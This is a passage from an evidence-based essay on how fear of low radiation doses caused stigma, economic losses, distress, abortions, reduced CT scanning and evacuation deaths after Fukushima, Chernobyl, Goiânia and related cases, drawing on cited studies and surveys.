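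or 1 in 500,000, whereas roughly 3 in 100 babies anywhere have a serious birth defect. As Nakayama and colleagues report, 94% of Fukushima residents received less than 1 mSv of external radiation in the first four months after the accident. Yet in the prefecture's first mental health survey, about 60% of adults from the evacuation zone thought that radiation was likely to affect future generations. In 2017 the Mitsubishi Research Institute asked 1,000 people in Tokyo a similar question about the people of Fukushima, and about half thought their descendants' health was likely to suffer.

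The boy in Yokohama had moved there in the summer of 2011. According to his lawyers, classmates later made him pay about 1.5 million yen for games and outings, telling him that his family must have compensation money. So the bullies were acting on resentment as well as the idea of contamination, and fear of radiation may have had little to do with the bullying. After the case became public, the education ministry asked schools about the roughly 12,000 children who had evacuated from their homes in Fukushima. In April 2017 it reported 199 cases of bullying, but linked only 13 to the disaster or the nuclear accident.

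The true number may well be higher, since schools often miss bullying or misjudge the motive. In a survey of 184 evacuees earlier that year by the Asahi Shimbun newspaper and the researcher Akira Imai, 18% said that they or their families had suffered bullying or discrimination, and another 44% had seen or heard of it happening to others. The respondents were mostly adults and the question was much broader, so the two results don't contradict each other.

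Many people who stayed in the prefecture felt the stigma too. Nakayama and colleagues asked residents whether "harmful rumour" had affected them. Those who said yes had an average anxiety score of 2.71 out of 5, compared with 2.09 for the others. The overall average was 2.47, which implies that roughly six in ten said yes. Anxious people may notice slights more readily, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that the rumours made anyone anxious.

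### Goiânia

In September 1987 two men in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned cancer clinic, hoping to sell it for scrap, and broke open its capsule of radioactive caesium. A scrapyard owner who bought the remains noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark, and friends and relatives took home pieces the size of rice grains. Four people died. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reported in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) that the authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, about 1 in 450.

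Most of the city had therefore escaped contamination, but other Brazilians shunned the whole region. Slovic and colleagues describe hotels elsewhere turning away people from Goiânia, pilots refusing to fly with them on board and others throwing stones at their cars. Hotel occupancy in the region fell by 60% for six weeks. Prices of clothing and other goods made in the city fell by 40% and stayed low for 30 to 45 days, although nobody showed that any of these goods were contaminated. The IAEA reports that sales of the state's main products, such as cattle, cereals and cloth, fell by a quarter. It also reports that some inhabitants faced discrimination even from relatives.

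Some caution was reasonable at first, because contaminated people could spread caesium to others, about fifty vehicles were contaminated, and bundles of contaminated waste paper had gone to other towns. But the hotels asked only where a traveller was from, when a careful person would have asked whether that traveller had passed a radiation check.

Dose readings alone did not reassure the people most affected. They judged whether their houses were clean by whether the radiation workers would accept water or coffee in them. Managers encouraged the workers to accept, and the IAEA says this made official statements more credible. The worst economic effects seem to have been brief. In a later official inquiry, about 90% of inhabitants reported no significant decline in their living standards or circumstances at work.

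### Yucca Mountain

Slovic's team studied Goiânia partly because they wanted to forecast how a nuclear waste repository would affect Nevada. In 1987 Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only candidate site for a national repository for the most radioactive waste. The researchers doubted that people could predict where they would go on holiday, so they used word association instead.

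Slovic, Flynn and Layman's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* reports that 3,334 people gave exactly 10,000 associations when asked what first came to mind about an underground nuclear waste repository. "Dangerous" came up 539 times, "danger" 378, "death" 306 and "safe" 37. According to the paper, two marks of stigma, peril and repulsion, dominated the answers. The typical respondent wanted to live 200 miles from such a repository, twice as far as from a chemical waste landfill.

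To connect images with behaviour, Slovic and colleagues surveyed about 800 residents of Phoenix, Arizona. Each person gave up to six associations for each of four cities or states and rated every association from −2 to +2. The sum of the ratings predicted fairly well where people wanted to go on holiday. It also predicted where they went over the next year and a half, though the researchers re-interviewed only about a third of them.

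About 10% of people asked about Nevada mentioned something nuclear, usually to do with the bomb-test site there. Their average score for the state was 0.18, compared with 2.56 for everyone else, and they ranked it lower as a holiday destination. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because a single association rated −2 instead of neutral lowers a person's summed score by two points. In the survey of cities, each point of difference between two places shifted about 3.7% of choices. If the same were true of states, a gap of 2.4 points would shift about 9%. That would be a real loss for a tourist economy if the nuclear images caused it.

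The repository had barely affected anyone's image of Las Vegas. Of more than 1,500 associations with the city, only two were nuclear. Las Vegas had also boomed for decades while the government exploded nuclear weapons at the test site. Slovic and colleagues replied that the tests were hidden from view, but tens of thousands of waste shipments by road and rail would be visible. In *Potential negative impacts of nuclear activities on local economies*, William Metz of Argonne National Laboratory challenged the forecast of economic losses. Slovic and two co-authors accused Metz of factual and conceptual errors in their reply, *Stigma Happens*.

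Both sides had funders with an interest in the answer. The US Energy Department, which wanted to build the repository, funds Argonne. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office, part of a state government that was fighting the repository, helped pay for the social amplification paper. Nobody tested the forecast, because the government abandoned the project in 2010 before any waste arrived.

### Fukushima's food

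The Japanese term for this kind of economic loss is *fuhyo higai*, translated as "reputational damage" or "harm from rumours". Naoya Sekiya, a disaster researcher at the University of Tokyo, uses it for losses that occur when people avoid food, goods or places that are actually safe, usually after heavy news coverage.

Since April 2012 Japan has limited radioactive caesium in ordinary food to 100 becquerels per kilogram (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The American limit is 1,200. An adult who eats a kilogram of food at the Japanese limit receives about 0.0013 mSv. Eating about 27 kilograms would match the dose from a coast-to-coast US flight.

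For several years Fukushima tested every bag of rice it produced, about ten million a year. It found 71 bags over the limit in 2012 and, as Nakayama and colleagues note, none from 2015 onwards. Prices recovered more slowly. The prefecture's peaches sold for about half as much in 2011 as in 2010, and years later its beef still sold for around a tenth less than the national average.

A stigma can go on costing farmers money after most of the fear has gone. In surveys by Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, the share of consumers who hesitated to buy food from Fukushima because of radiation fell from about 19% in 2013 to about 6% in 2023. Part of the price gap probably persisted because shops had found other suppliers and saw no reason to switch back. Surveys for the agriculture ministry also found that wholesalers and retailers believed their customers were more reluctant than they were.

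### The treated water and China's bans

In July 2023, China's customs authority said it would ban food from ten Japanese prefectures over the plan to release treated water from Fukushima Daiichi (Hong Kong Free Press, *China bans food imports from 10 Japanese prefectures*, 2023). When the release began that August, China, which calls the water "nuclear-contaminated", banned all Japanese seafood.

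Three years of tests have not supported the ban. According to the Consulate-General of Japan in Hong Kong, in *More than 3 years have passed since the commencement of the discharge* (2026), Japan found measurable tritium in only six seafood samples, at about one becquerel per kilogram. Even under the linear model, eating a kilogram of that seafood would add a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 500 billion. No sample exceeded the caesium limit. The consulate is not neutral, but Chinese laboratories have taken part in IAEA joint sampling, and the consulate says Beijing announced that they had found nothing abnormal.

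In June 2025 China agreed to resume seafood imports from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures. Fortune's *China partially lifts ban on Japanese seafood imports* (2025) described this as partly mending the dispute. Shipments had just restarted when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament on 7 November that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China suspended the imports again on 19 November.

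Chinese officials gave several reasons for suspending Japanese seafood imports again, though nobody reported any change in the water itself. According to China Daily, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that Japan had not supplied promised technical documents, and that after Takaichi's remarks its seafood would have "no market" anyway. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, reported that China wanted to monitor the water. In Adnkronos' *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again* (2025), unnamed sources say that Beijing would stop accepting applications to re-register Japanese exporters because the screening would take too long.

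The suspension was still in force in August 2026, according to *Safety tests clear Fukushima seafood, but bans persist* (The Star, 2026). Russia also bans all Japanese seafood, while Hong Kong and Macao ban seafood from ten prefectures. In November, *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) listed the seafood ban among Beijing's measures against Japan, along with limits on rare-earth exports and warnings to tourists. Japan Today reported that Takaichi visited China for a summit that month but left without formal talks with President Xi Jinping.

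Some of the fear in China was real. In August 2023 shoppers rushed to buy salt, partly because they thought the sea would be contaminated. But the timing of the second ban fits the quarrel over Taiwan far better than it fits any radiation measurement. China could cite the stigma to justify a ban, and it seems to have chosen when to do so for diplomatic reasons.

The ban has been expensive. Abalone from Iwate, a prefecture north of Fukushima, sold for 120,000 to 140,000 yen per ten kilograms before the release, but the price fell as low as 60,000 yen in 2025. By 5 August 2026, TEPCO had paid 96.7 billion yen on about 1,100 claims for losses from the water release. It classes these losses as damage from "harmful rumours", a term that poorly describes the effect of an import ban. A Japanese wholesaler who offers half the old price for abalone may have no doubts about its safety, but no longer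 have Chinese customers to sell it to.

### Contagion and "no safe dose"

People often ignore quantity when they think about contamination. In experiments that the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues published in 1986, people were much less willing to drink juice after a dead, sterilised cockroach had touched it, even though they knew it was harmless. Rozin calls this the law of contagion, in which brief contact transfers something bad and the amount hardly matters. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic found a similar pattern in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), where ordinary people were much more inclined than toxicologists to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose.

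"No safe dose" seems to confirm this intuition, although the linear model behind it contradicts it by tying the risk to the amount.

The message also makes stigma harder to end. The sociologist Kai Erikson, whom Slovic, Flynn and Layman quote, observed that nobody sounds an "all clear" after a radiation accident. An official who accepts the linear model can't tell a worried family that marrying someone from Fukushima carries no added risk, only that it is about 1 in 500,000. Someone who thinks in terms of contagion will take that as confirmation that the marriage is risky.

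Still, the message can't have created the stigma by itself. Airline crews commonly receive 2 to 5 mSv a year from cosmic rays, so over a career many of them receive more than most Fukushima residents got from the accident, yet people don't call them germs or warn others against marrying them. Japanese people with leprosy and victims of mercury poisoning at Minamata also lost jobs and marriages, though no official had told the public that every trace of mercury was dangerous. The bullies in Yokohama also went beyond anything in the message. External radiation does not make a person radioactive, and an evacuee with no contamination on their skin or clothes is no danger to a classmate.

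The "no safe dose" message probably did the most harm to marriage prospects, because the geneticists' warning about descendants gave a scientific reason for an old prejudice about bad blood. Even in marriage, people discriminated against those they associated with the bomb or the accident, not against the far larger number who had received X-rays.

### When "reputational" becomes an accusation

Calling a loss reputational assumes that the product is safe, so anyone who questions its safety can seem to be causing the damage. In *Radiation Brain Moms and Citizen Scientists* (2016), the sociologist Aya Hirata Kimura describes how mothers who worried about food after the accident were accused of hysteria and of hurting Fukushima's farmers. Some of them were asking about school lunches in 2011, when beef above the limit had reached the shops.

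Officials' critics have sometimes been wrong on the facts. In 2014 the comic *Oishinbo* showed characters having nosebleeds after visiting Fukushima Daiichi, and the prefecture protested that it was spreading harmful rumours. The prefecture had good grounds to object, because radiation does not cause nosebleeds at the doses such visitors receive. But people who asked what was in the plant's water tanks were not spreading a rumour. TEPCO and the government had long described the water as containing essentially only tritium, and in 2018 TEPCO acknowledged that about 80% of it still held other radioactive substances above the limits for release. TEPCO promised to treat that water again.

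Some farmers reject the label "rumour" for a different reason. They say that the caesium in their soil is real damage, for which TEPCO is responsible, and that the label shifts the blame to consumers. But the category also lets producers whose food is uncontaminated claim compensation, which they would lose if the category disappeared. TEPCO could keep paying them without blaming rumours, by recording separately how much of each loss came from contamination, customers' reluctance and a foreign government's ban.

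## Distress, abortions and refused medical care

Fear of radiation can also harm people who are not shunned. After the reactor accidents, some people became anxious or depressed, and some women ended pregnancies they had wanted. Some critics of the linear model say that patients now refuse useful X-rays.

It is hard to show that fear caused any of this, because a depressed evacuee may also have received a dose of radiation, lost a house and a job, and stopped believing officials. Researchers have to compare people with similar doses and losses and show that the more frightened ones fared worse afterwards. They have to measure fear first, because depression itself makes people expect the worst. The fear also need not come from the message that no dose is safe. For example, some people may expect fallout to kill them within a month, which the linear model does not imply.

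### Chernobyl's mothers and clean-up workers

The best-known claim about mental health comes from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. According to WHO's *Chernobyl*, a 2005 press release, the Forum considered mental illness "the largest public health problem created by the accident". Its health experts repeated this in their full report in 2006. The Forum also blamed myths about radiation for a "paralyzing fatalism" among residents. UN News' *Poverty, mental health greatest stumbling blocks for Chernobyl survivors, UN* also lists poverty and lifestyle diseases among the problems the Forum found.

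Havenaar (2006), in *Psychological Factors Affecting Health after the Chernobyl Disaster*, asked what evidence supported the Chernobyl Forum's (2005) conclusion. The Forum cited surveys in which exposed people had twice as much anxiety as unexposed people and were three to four times as likely to report several unexplained physical symptoms. The surveys used questionnaires, and far fewer people had a diagnosable mental illness.

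Evelyn Bromet, an American psychiatric epidemiologist, ran some of the most careful studies. In 1997 her team compared 300 mothers who had moved to Kyiv from the Chernobyl area with 300 mothers of their children's classmates. *Determinants of participation in a longitudinal two-stage study of the health consequences* describes the team's questionnaires, which included a 90-item checklist of psychological symptoms, nine questions about worry over illness and seven about distrust of the authorities. The evacuated mothers rated their children's health worse than the other mothers did, although the two groups of children differed little in their own answers, school marks and medical examinations.

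In *Subjective health legacy of the Chornobyl accident*, Bromet, Taormina and colleagues (2009) followed up the children at age 19 and added 325 other young people from Kyiv. The evacuees rated their own health lowest. Physical examinations and blood tests were similar across the groups, except that more evacuees had enlarged thyroids, so some of their concern had a physical basis. All of the families had lived through the poverty that followed the Soviet collapse, so poverty is unlikely to explain the difference, but only the evacuees had lost their homes to the accident.

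Three Mile Island is a cleaner comparison, because the doses were tiny and most families who left soon went home. Bromet and colleagues reported in 1982 that mothers of young children there had more anxiety and depression in the year after the accident than mothers near another Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Radiation and lost homes can't explain this difference, but confusing official instructions might. The mothers' fear was also largely about what the reactor would do next.

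The men who cleaned up after Chernobyl had more serious problems. Loganovsky, Havenaar, Bromet and colleagues (2008) interviewed 295 of them and 397 other men eighteen years after the accident. In the previous year 14.9% of the clean-up workers had suffered from depression, compared with 7.1% of the others, and 4.1% had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.0%.

Workers with greater exposure had worse PTSD and physical symptoms. Radiation may have harmed their brains, or the jobs with the most radiation may have been the most frightening. *Risk of Developing Non-Cancerous Central Nervous System Diseases Due to Ionizing Radiation* cites a study of 326 Ukrainian workers in which mental disorders increased with dose, although all the doses were under 500 mSv. *Radiation Risk Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Ukrainian Chornobyl Catastrophe Liquidators* describes radiation's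 role as still unclear. These workers also had more reason to worry than most, because a dose of a few hundred millisieverts raises the risk of cancer.

Children exposed before birth provide some evidence against a direct effect of radiation at much lower doses. Heiervang, Mednick and colleagues (2011), in *The psychological well-being of Norwegian adolescents exposed in utero to radiation*, studied 53 teenagers from parts of Norway with heavy fallout. They reported few psychological problems and their mothers reported even fewer, whereas mothers in the former Soviet Union had reported many. Norwegian families had not lost their homes or their country. However, 53 teenagers are too few to rule out a small effect of radiation.

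McLean, Adlen and colleagues (2017), in *A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects*, found a consensus that Chernobyl damaged mental health. They attributed the damage to both fear and "social disruption". There is no good way to tell from the Chernobyl studies how much each contributed.

### Evacuees from Fukushima

Japanese researchers began measuring distress much sooner. In January 2012, ten months after the accident, the Fukushima Health Management Survey posted questionnaires to 180,604 people from the evacuation zone. The questionnaires included the K6 scale, six questions about how often a person has felt, for example, nervous, hopeless or worthless in the past 30 days. Scores run from 0 to 24, and the researchers counted 13 or more as psychological distress.

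*Psychological distress and the perception of radiation risks* (Suzuki, Yabe et al., 2015) reports on a survey of people from Fukushima, 40.7% of whom replied. Of the 59,807 who gave usable answers, 14.6% were distressed, compared with 6.2% in other areas hit by the earthquake and tsunami and a little over 4% in Japan in normal times. Many tsunami survivors had also lost homes and relatives, so those losses alone probably don't explain the gap. But tsunami survivors tended to stay close to their old towns, while some people from Fukushima moved as far as Okinawa and Hokkaido.

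The survey also asked how likely people thought it was that their current exposure would cause immediate harm (such as death within a month), later illness (such as cancer) or harm to their future children and grandchildren. After adjusting for mental health history, damaged houses, bereavement and lost work, Suzuki and colleagues found that the odds of distress were 1.64 times as high among people who thought immediate harm very likely, 1.48 times as high for later illness and 2.17 times as high for harm to descendants. Losses were about as strongly linked to distress, with odds 1.50 times as high among bereaved people and 1.55 times as high among those living away from their own homes. People with four or more hardships had 2.66 times the odds of those with one or none. The researchers did not adjust for trust in officials, so distrust may explain some of the apparent effect of fear.

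**Dose and distress.** Kunii, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Severe Psychological Distress of Evacuees in Evacuation Zone*, compared distress in each municipality with the radiation levels in a local newspaper. The two were closely correlated (0.77), and distress ranged from 8.6% in Kawamata to 18.8% in Namie. That might suggest that radiation itself was responsible. Miura, Nagao and colleagues (2022), in *Associations Between External Radiation Doses and the Risk of Psychological Distress*, tested this with estimates of each person's own dose:

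| Estimated dose in the first four months | Distressed | Thought harm to descendants likely or very likely | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 mSv | 15.1% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| 1 to 2 mSv | 14.0% | 60.8% | 53.3% |
| 2 mSv or more | 15.0% | 59.2% | 74.1% |

Neither distress nor the belief that radiation would harm descendants rose with dose. The pattern across towns probably reflects evacuation and fear instead. People from the most contaminated towns had to leave, and those who left early could receive a small dose and still lose their homes. The researchers had no dose estimate for 43% of respondents and filled the gaps statistically, but the lack of a trend makes radiation damage a poor explanation for distress at these doses.

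The same data allow a rough upper estimate of how much distress fear of radiation might have caused. About 20% of those who thought harm to descendants likely were distressed, compared with 6.7% of those who thought it unlikely. The second figure is close to the 6.2% in the tsunami areas, so fear could account for nearly all the extra distress among evacuees. The true share is probably lower, because the comparison adjusts for nothing and people who had lost more were also more afraid of radiation.

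*Perception of Radiation Risk as a Predictor of Mid-Term Mental Health* (Miura, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) followed 36,056 evacuees from January 2012 to January 2013 to examine whether perceived risk came before distress. Most (80.3%) were not distressed in either year, 6.5% were distressed in both, 7.8% recovered and 5.3% became distressed. Among people who were not distressed in 2012, the odds of becoming distressed were almost three times as high for those who thought immediate harm was very likely as for those who thought it was very unlikely.

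After adjustment for all the other factors, only the link between women's belief in immediate harm and their later distress remained statistically significant. The adjustments may have removed too much, because they included symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which fear of radiation could have caused. But the remaining link gives little support to those who blame the no-safe-dose message, because no version of that message implies that the doses evacuees were receiving in 2012 would kill people within a month.

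The belief in harm to descendants fits the message better, but it greatly overstates the risk predicted by the model, which is about 1 in 500,000 for a parent who has received 1 mSv. Someone who believes that such harm is "very likely" has either misunderstood the model or got the idea elsewhere, such as from stories about the atomic bomb survivors.

*Long-Term, Community-based Approach for Affected People Having Problems With Mental Health* (Maeda, Harigane and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of distressed adults fell from 14.6% in 2012 to 5.7% in 2019, while the share who thought harm to descendants was likely fell from 60.2% to 36.0%. Both fell mostly in the first four years. The response rate halved over the same period, to 19.9%, so the recovery may look better than it was. Among those who replied in 2012, people who dropped out by the next survey had been only slightly more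 distressed than those who stayed (15.2% against 14.3%), but nobody knows how the people who never replied were doing. In 2019, distress was still more common among evacuees living outside the prefecture (8.1%) than among those inside it (5.3%).

Worry may also have had a small benefit. *Roles of children and their parents in the reduction of radiation risk* (Fujimura, Komasa and colleagues, 2017) reports radiation badge readings from children in Nihonmatsu, a city near the evacuation zone. Middle-school pupils from very cautious families received an average of 0.60 mSv a year above background, compared with 0.69 mSv for those whose families were "not so much" cautious. Even if caution caused the whole difference, each year of it would lower a child's risk of fatal cancer by only about 1 in 220,000, using the official slope. There was no clear benefit for younger children after accounting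 for where they lived.

### Abortions after Chernobyl

In 1986 many pregnant women in Europe feared that fallout would deform their babies. The most quoted estimate of how many ended their pregnancies comes from Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues (1987), in *The victims of chernobyl in Greece*. Most abortions in Greece were then illegal and went unrecorded, so the researchers estimated the number from births. Far fewer babies than expected were born in January 1987, which suggested that women had ended about 23% of early pregnancies in May 1986, or some 2,500 wanted pregnancies in all. The average dose in Greece was around 1 mSv.

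Couples putting off having a child could also reduce births, but only by a little in January 1987. Pregnancy lasts about 38 weeks from conception, so most pregnancies due that month began between about 10 April and 10 May 1986, many of them before anyone knew about the accident. Abortions are a plausible explanation for the rest of a January shortfall. By February, the delay in having children could explain the whole shortfall.

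The Italian figures suggest that many couples delayed conceiving. *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* found that births fell by 7.2% in February 1987 but rose by 4.8% from April to June. The total for the first half of the year was 264,241, slightly more than the 263,659 expected. In June 1986, recorded abortions rose by 12.7% in Campania, but by only 1.6% in Lombardy and not at all in Lazio.

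*Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, quotes another Italian estimate of 28 to 52 unnecessary abortions a day for five months, or roughly 4,200 to 7,800 in total. That is hard to reconcile with a normal number of births in early 1987, unless other couples conceived more children than usual later in 1986.

The abortion rate also rose in Denmark, especially where measured radiation had increased most, though the ministry describes the rise as slight. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) concludes that public debate and anxiety "caused" more fetal deaths than the accident did, because the extra radiation was too low to be expected to cause birth defects. The ministry lists no increase in abortions in Sweden, Norway or Hungary, but *Pregnancy Outcome in Sweden After the Chernobyl Accident* (1994) reports fewer conceptions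 and a possible rise in abortions in autumn 1986.

Melikhova (2013), in *Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986*, rejects the claim that fear of Chernobyl measurably increased abortions. She compared official figures for fifteen European countries and found a significant rise only in Greece and Slovakia, both of which legalised abortion in 1986. She found no significant rise in Ukraine, Belarus or the five most contaminated Soviet regions.

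Her evidence is strong against a large effect but weaker against a small one. Legalisation can explain why Greece recorded more abortions, but the law changed in July, too late to explain the missing January births. A brief rise can also be hard to see in yearly totals. Italy recorded roughly 200,000 abortions a year, so even the estimate of 4,200 to 7,800 extra abortions would have added 2% to 4%. Abortion was so common in the Soviet Union that several thousand more would barely have changed the total.

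Much larger totals still circulate, for example in VICE's *Why hundreds of thousands of women ended their pregnancies after Chernobyl*, which includes Hungary among the countries with a major increase. Such claims often go back to a 1987 article in The Journal of Nuclear Medicine, which attributed to the IAEA an estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 abortions in Western Europe. The Greek and Italian estimates total about 6,700 to 10,300, and the Danish increase was small. Western Europe had about 350,000 births a month, so if women had ended 100,000 wanted pregnancies within a few weeks, birth registries across the continent would have shown a loss of more than a quarter of a month's births.

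A few thousand abortions of wanted pregnancies would still be a serious harm, probably greater than the harm the fallout did to unborn children in those countries. The linear model did not justify them, because it covers cancer and inherited mutations, not malformations. The ICRP puts the threshold for malformations at around 100 mGy, about a hundred times the average Greek dose. A doctor who told a pregnant woman that any dose might deform her baby was applying "no safe dose" to malformations, for which scientists recognise a safe dose.

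Fukushima did not see a similar wave of abortions. *Study Protocol for the Fukushima Health Management Survey* reports no significant increase in abortions or miscarriages in the prefecture. But research cited in *Reduction in live births in Japan* found that births in Fukushima City fell by about 10% in the two years after the accident, possibly because couples waited to have children or young families moved away.

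### Refusing scans

*Epidemiology Without Biology* (Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel, 2016) blames the linear model for a "growing fear-driven refusal" of CT scans and X-rays that could save lives. A CT scan combines many X-ray images and gives a larger dose than an ordinary X-ray. If the "no safe dose" message leads patients to refuse scans they need, people who have never been near a reactor could die.

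Studies of parents warned about radiation from CT scans found few refusals. Larson and colleagues (2007) gave 100 American parents a leaflet about radiation before their children's scans. Many more parents then understood that a scan might slightly raise the risk of cancer, but none refused or postponed it. Boutis and colleagues (2013) asked 742 parents in Toronto about an imaginary head scan. The share willing to go ahead fell from about 90% to about 70% after they heard about the cancer risk, but only about 6% said they would refuse. Parents may be even less likely to refuse in a real emergency when a doctor recommends the scan.

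Many patients never received a warning about radiation. *Radiological informed consent in cardiovascular imaging* cites a survey in an American emergency department where only 7% of CT patients said anyone had told them about the risks, and 3% thought the scan had raised their risk of cancer. Some parents want scans that doctors consider unnecessary. *Assessment of Cost-Effectiveness of Computerized Cranial Tomography in Children* describes parents who insisted on a head scan even after doctors had explained the dangers.

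The best evidence that a nuclear accident changed the use of scans comes from *Influence of the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (Aso, Matsui and Yasunaga, 2020), which examined Japanese insurance records for 40,440 children with mild head injuries. If the earlier trend had continued, 37.0% would have had a CT scan in 2011, but 34.1% did. Adjusted for trends and for differences between patients and hospitals, the odds of a scan were 27% lower after the accident. The result was similar when the analysis covered only 2010 and 2011, which makes gradual changes in medical practice a less likely explanation.

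The records don't show whether parents refused scans or doctors stopped suggesting them. Either way, much of the reduction was probably good for the children, because most mild head injuries don't need a scan. A typical head CT gives about 2 mSv, which on the official slope adds a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000, and probably more for a child. That risk is small compared with the benefit of finding a dangerous bleed, but there is no reason to take it for a bump that a doctor could safely watch.

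Aso and colleagues also looked for serious brain injuries that doctors had missed at the first visit. They found two among about 11,700 children before the accident and five among about 28,800 afterwards, almost the same rate. With only seven cases, the true change in the odds of a missed injury could have been anywhere from an 87% fall to a fourfold rise.

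## Deaths and illness from evacuation, strict limits and mass screening

For many frail old people, leaving the area around the Fukushima plant was far more dangerous than staying. Some critics of the linear model blame the deaths that followed on an exaggerated fear of small doses, but the authorities made several decisions for different reasons. In March 2011 they ordered an emergency evacuation while the reactors were out of control and nobody knew how large the doses would be. They then kept some towns closed for years, and set strict targets for cleaning up soil and limits on radioactivity in food. Fear of small doses explains the clean-up targets much better than it explains the first evacuation.

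### Moving hospital patients and nursing-home residents

On 12 March 2011 the government ordered everyone within 20 km of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. Futaba Hospital, about 4.5 km from the plant, had many bedridden patients. Two days later, rescuers drove a group from the hospital and its nursing home about 230 km to a school gymnasium, with no medical staff on board. Three died on the way and eleven more by the next morning. The parliamentary commission on the accident found that about 60 patients had died by the end of March from complications of the evacuation.

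Nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma were 20 to 30 km from the plant, in a zone where the government told people to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. All of the homes were evacuated within about two weeks. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) followed 328 people who were living in five of these homes on the day of the earthquake. By about the end of the year, 75 of them had died, a death rate 2.7 times that of the previous five years. At the earlier rate, about 28 would have died.

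The distance residents travelled made no clear difference, but the quality of care probably did. Three homes were evacuated without government help, in unsuitable vehicles, to places that were not ready for them. Residents slept on thin mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. A fourth home had government help, but deaths there still rose sharply. In the fifth, which had its own medical service and moved only once, the death rate did not rise. That home specialised in rehabilitation, though, so its residents may have been stronger to begin with.

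Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed put. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, found one in the neighbouring city of Soma, where two homes did not evacuate. They compared these with three of the Minamisoma homes, adjusting for age, sex and need for care. Their survival curves imply that the risk of dying within 90 days rose from 2.6% to 21.4% in the homes that left, and from 3.2% to 7.9% in those that stayed. The extra risk in the homes that left was therefore

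$$(21.4 - 2.6) - (7.9 - 3.2) \approx 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

or about one resident in seven. Part of this may come from the week before the move, because two of the three homes had no heating and struggled to prepare food.

The residents avoided very little radiation by leaving. Murakami and colleagues estimated that someone who stayed until 20 June, when many local hospitals had started admitting patients again, would have received about 0.4 mSv more than someone who left on 22 March. For an 80-year-old woman, that extra dose adds about a 1 in 480,000 risk of fatal cancer. The risk is low partly because most people of that age die of something else before a radiation-induced cancer can develop.

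Comparing deaths alone could mislead, since a cancer might cost a young nurse decades of life and a frail resident only months. Murakami and colleagues therefore added up the days of life lost in each group. Dividing their totals by the 191 residents and 184 staff gives these averages:

| Scenario | Days lost per resident | Days lost per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving on 22 March (all causes linked to the disaster) | 58 | not measured |
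| Radiation from staying until 20 June | 0.009 (13 minutes) | 0.14 (3.4 hours) |
| Radiation from a dose of 20 mSv | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Radiation from a dose of 100 mSv | 2.8 | 29 |

Judging by the homes in Soma, the residents would probably have lost about five of the 58 days even without an evacuation. By extrapolation from the residents' figures, staying would have shortened their lives as much as moving did only at a dose of roughly 1,000 mSv or more, which is enough to cause radiation sickness.

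The balance is different for the staff. A woman of 20 who received 100 mSv would lose 49 days of life on average, almost as much as a resident lost by moving. There can be good reasons to send young nurses away and to leave their patients where they are, but patients who stay need nurses to care for them.

Murakami and colleagues do not blame the managers, who had no evacuation plan, were short of drugs and could not know what would happen next at the reactors. The study did not measure how residents would have fared if they had stayed three more months in a badly supplied city.

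### Disaster-related deaths and later illness

Japanese municipalities certify a "disaster-related death" when a panel decides that someone died from the indirect effects of a disaster, such as exhaustion in a shelter or the loss of medical care. The family then receives condolence money. By the end of 2024, municipalities in Fukushima Prefecture had certified about 2,350 such deaths, while the earthquake and tsunami had directly killed about 1,600 people there. Miyagi, where the tsunami killed far more people, had fewer than 1,000 certified deaths.

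The obvious explanation for the difference is long displacement caused by the nuclear accident, but the total is a poor estimate of how many people the evacuation killed. It includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami. Panels also used different standards, and some families never applied for certification. Certification doesn't show how much longer the person would otherwise have lived.

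Evacuees also had more long-term illness. Mc Laughlin cites convincing evidence that diabetes and high blood fats increased after the disaster because people's lives had changed. One of the diabetes studies, led by Murakami and published in 2017, estimated that in Minamisoma and Soma the additional diabetes would shorten people's lives by about two weeks on average, and radiation by about two and a half days. Evacuation can't be the whole cause, because diabetes also became more common among people who stayed or soon came home. They too had lost jobs, neighbours and places to exercise.

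In its 2020/2021 report, UNSCEAR found no harm to the health of Fukushima residents that it could directly attribute to radiation exposure, and it did not expect any future increase in cancer to be detectable. Average doses to adult evacuees in the first year ranged from less than 0.1 to about 5.5 mSv, depending on where they had lived. McLean and colleagues concluded in 2017 that evacuation, continued displacement and fear had caused substantial ill health.

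The fallout could still cause cancer deaths even if the increase is "not detectable". In 2013 UNSCEAR estimated the lifetime dose to the whole population of Japan at about 48,000 person-sieverts. At the official slope, that dose would cause 2,400 cancer deaths, almost the same as the number of disaster-related deaths. The ICRP advises against such calculations, and the true number may be close to zero. But people who accept the linear model can't claim with certainty that evacuation killed more people than the fallout will, although they can say that moving frail residents did them far more harm than the radiation they avoided would have done.

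### Why people left in March 2011

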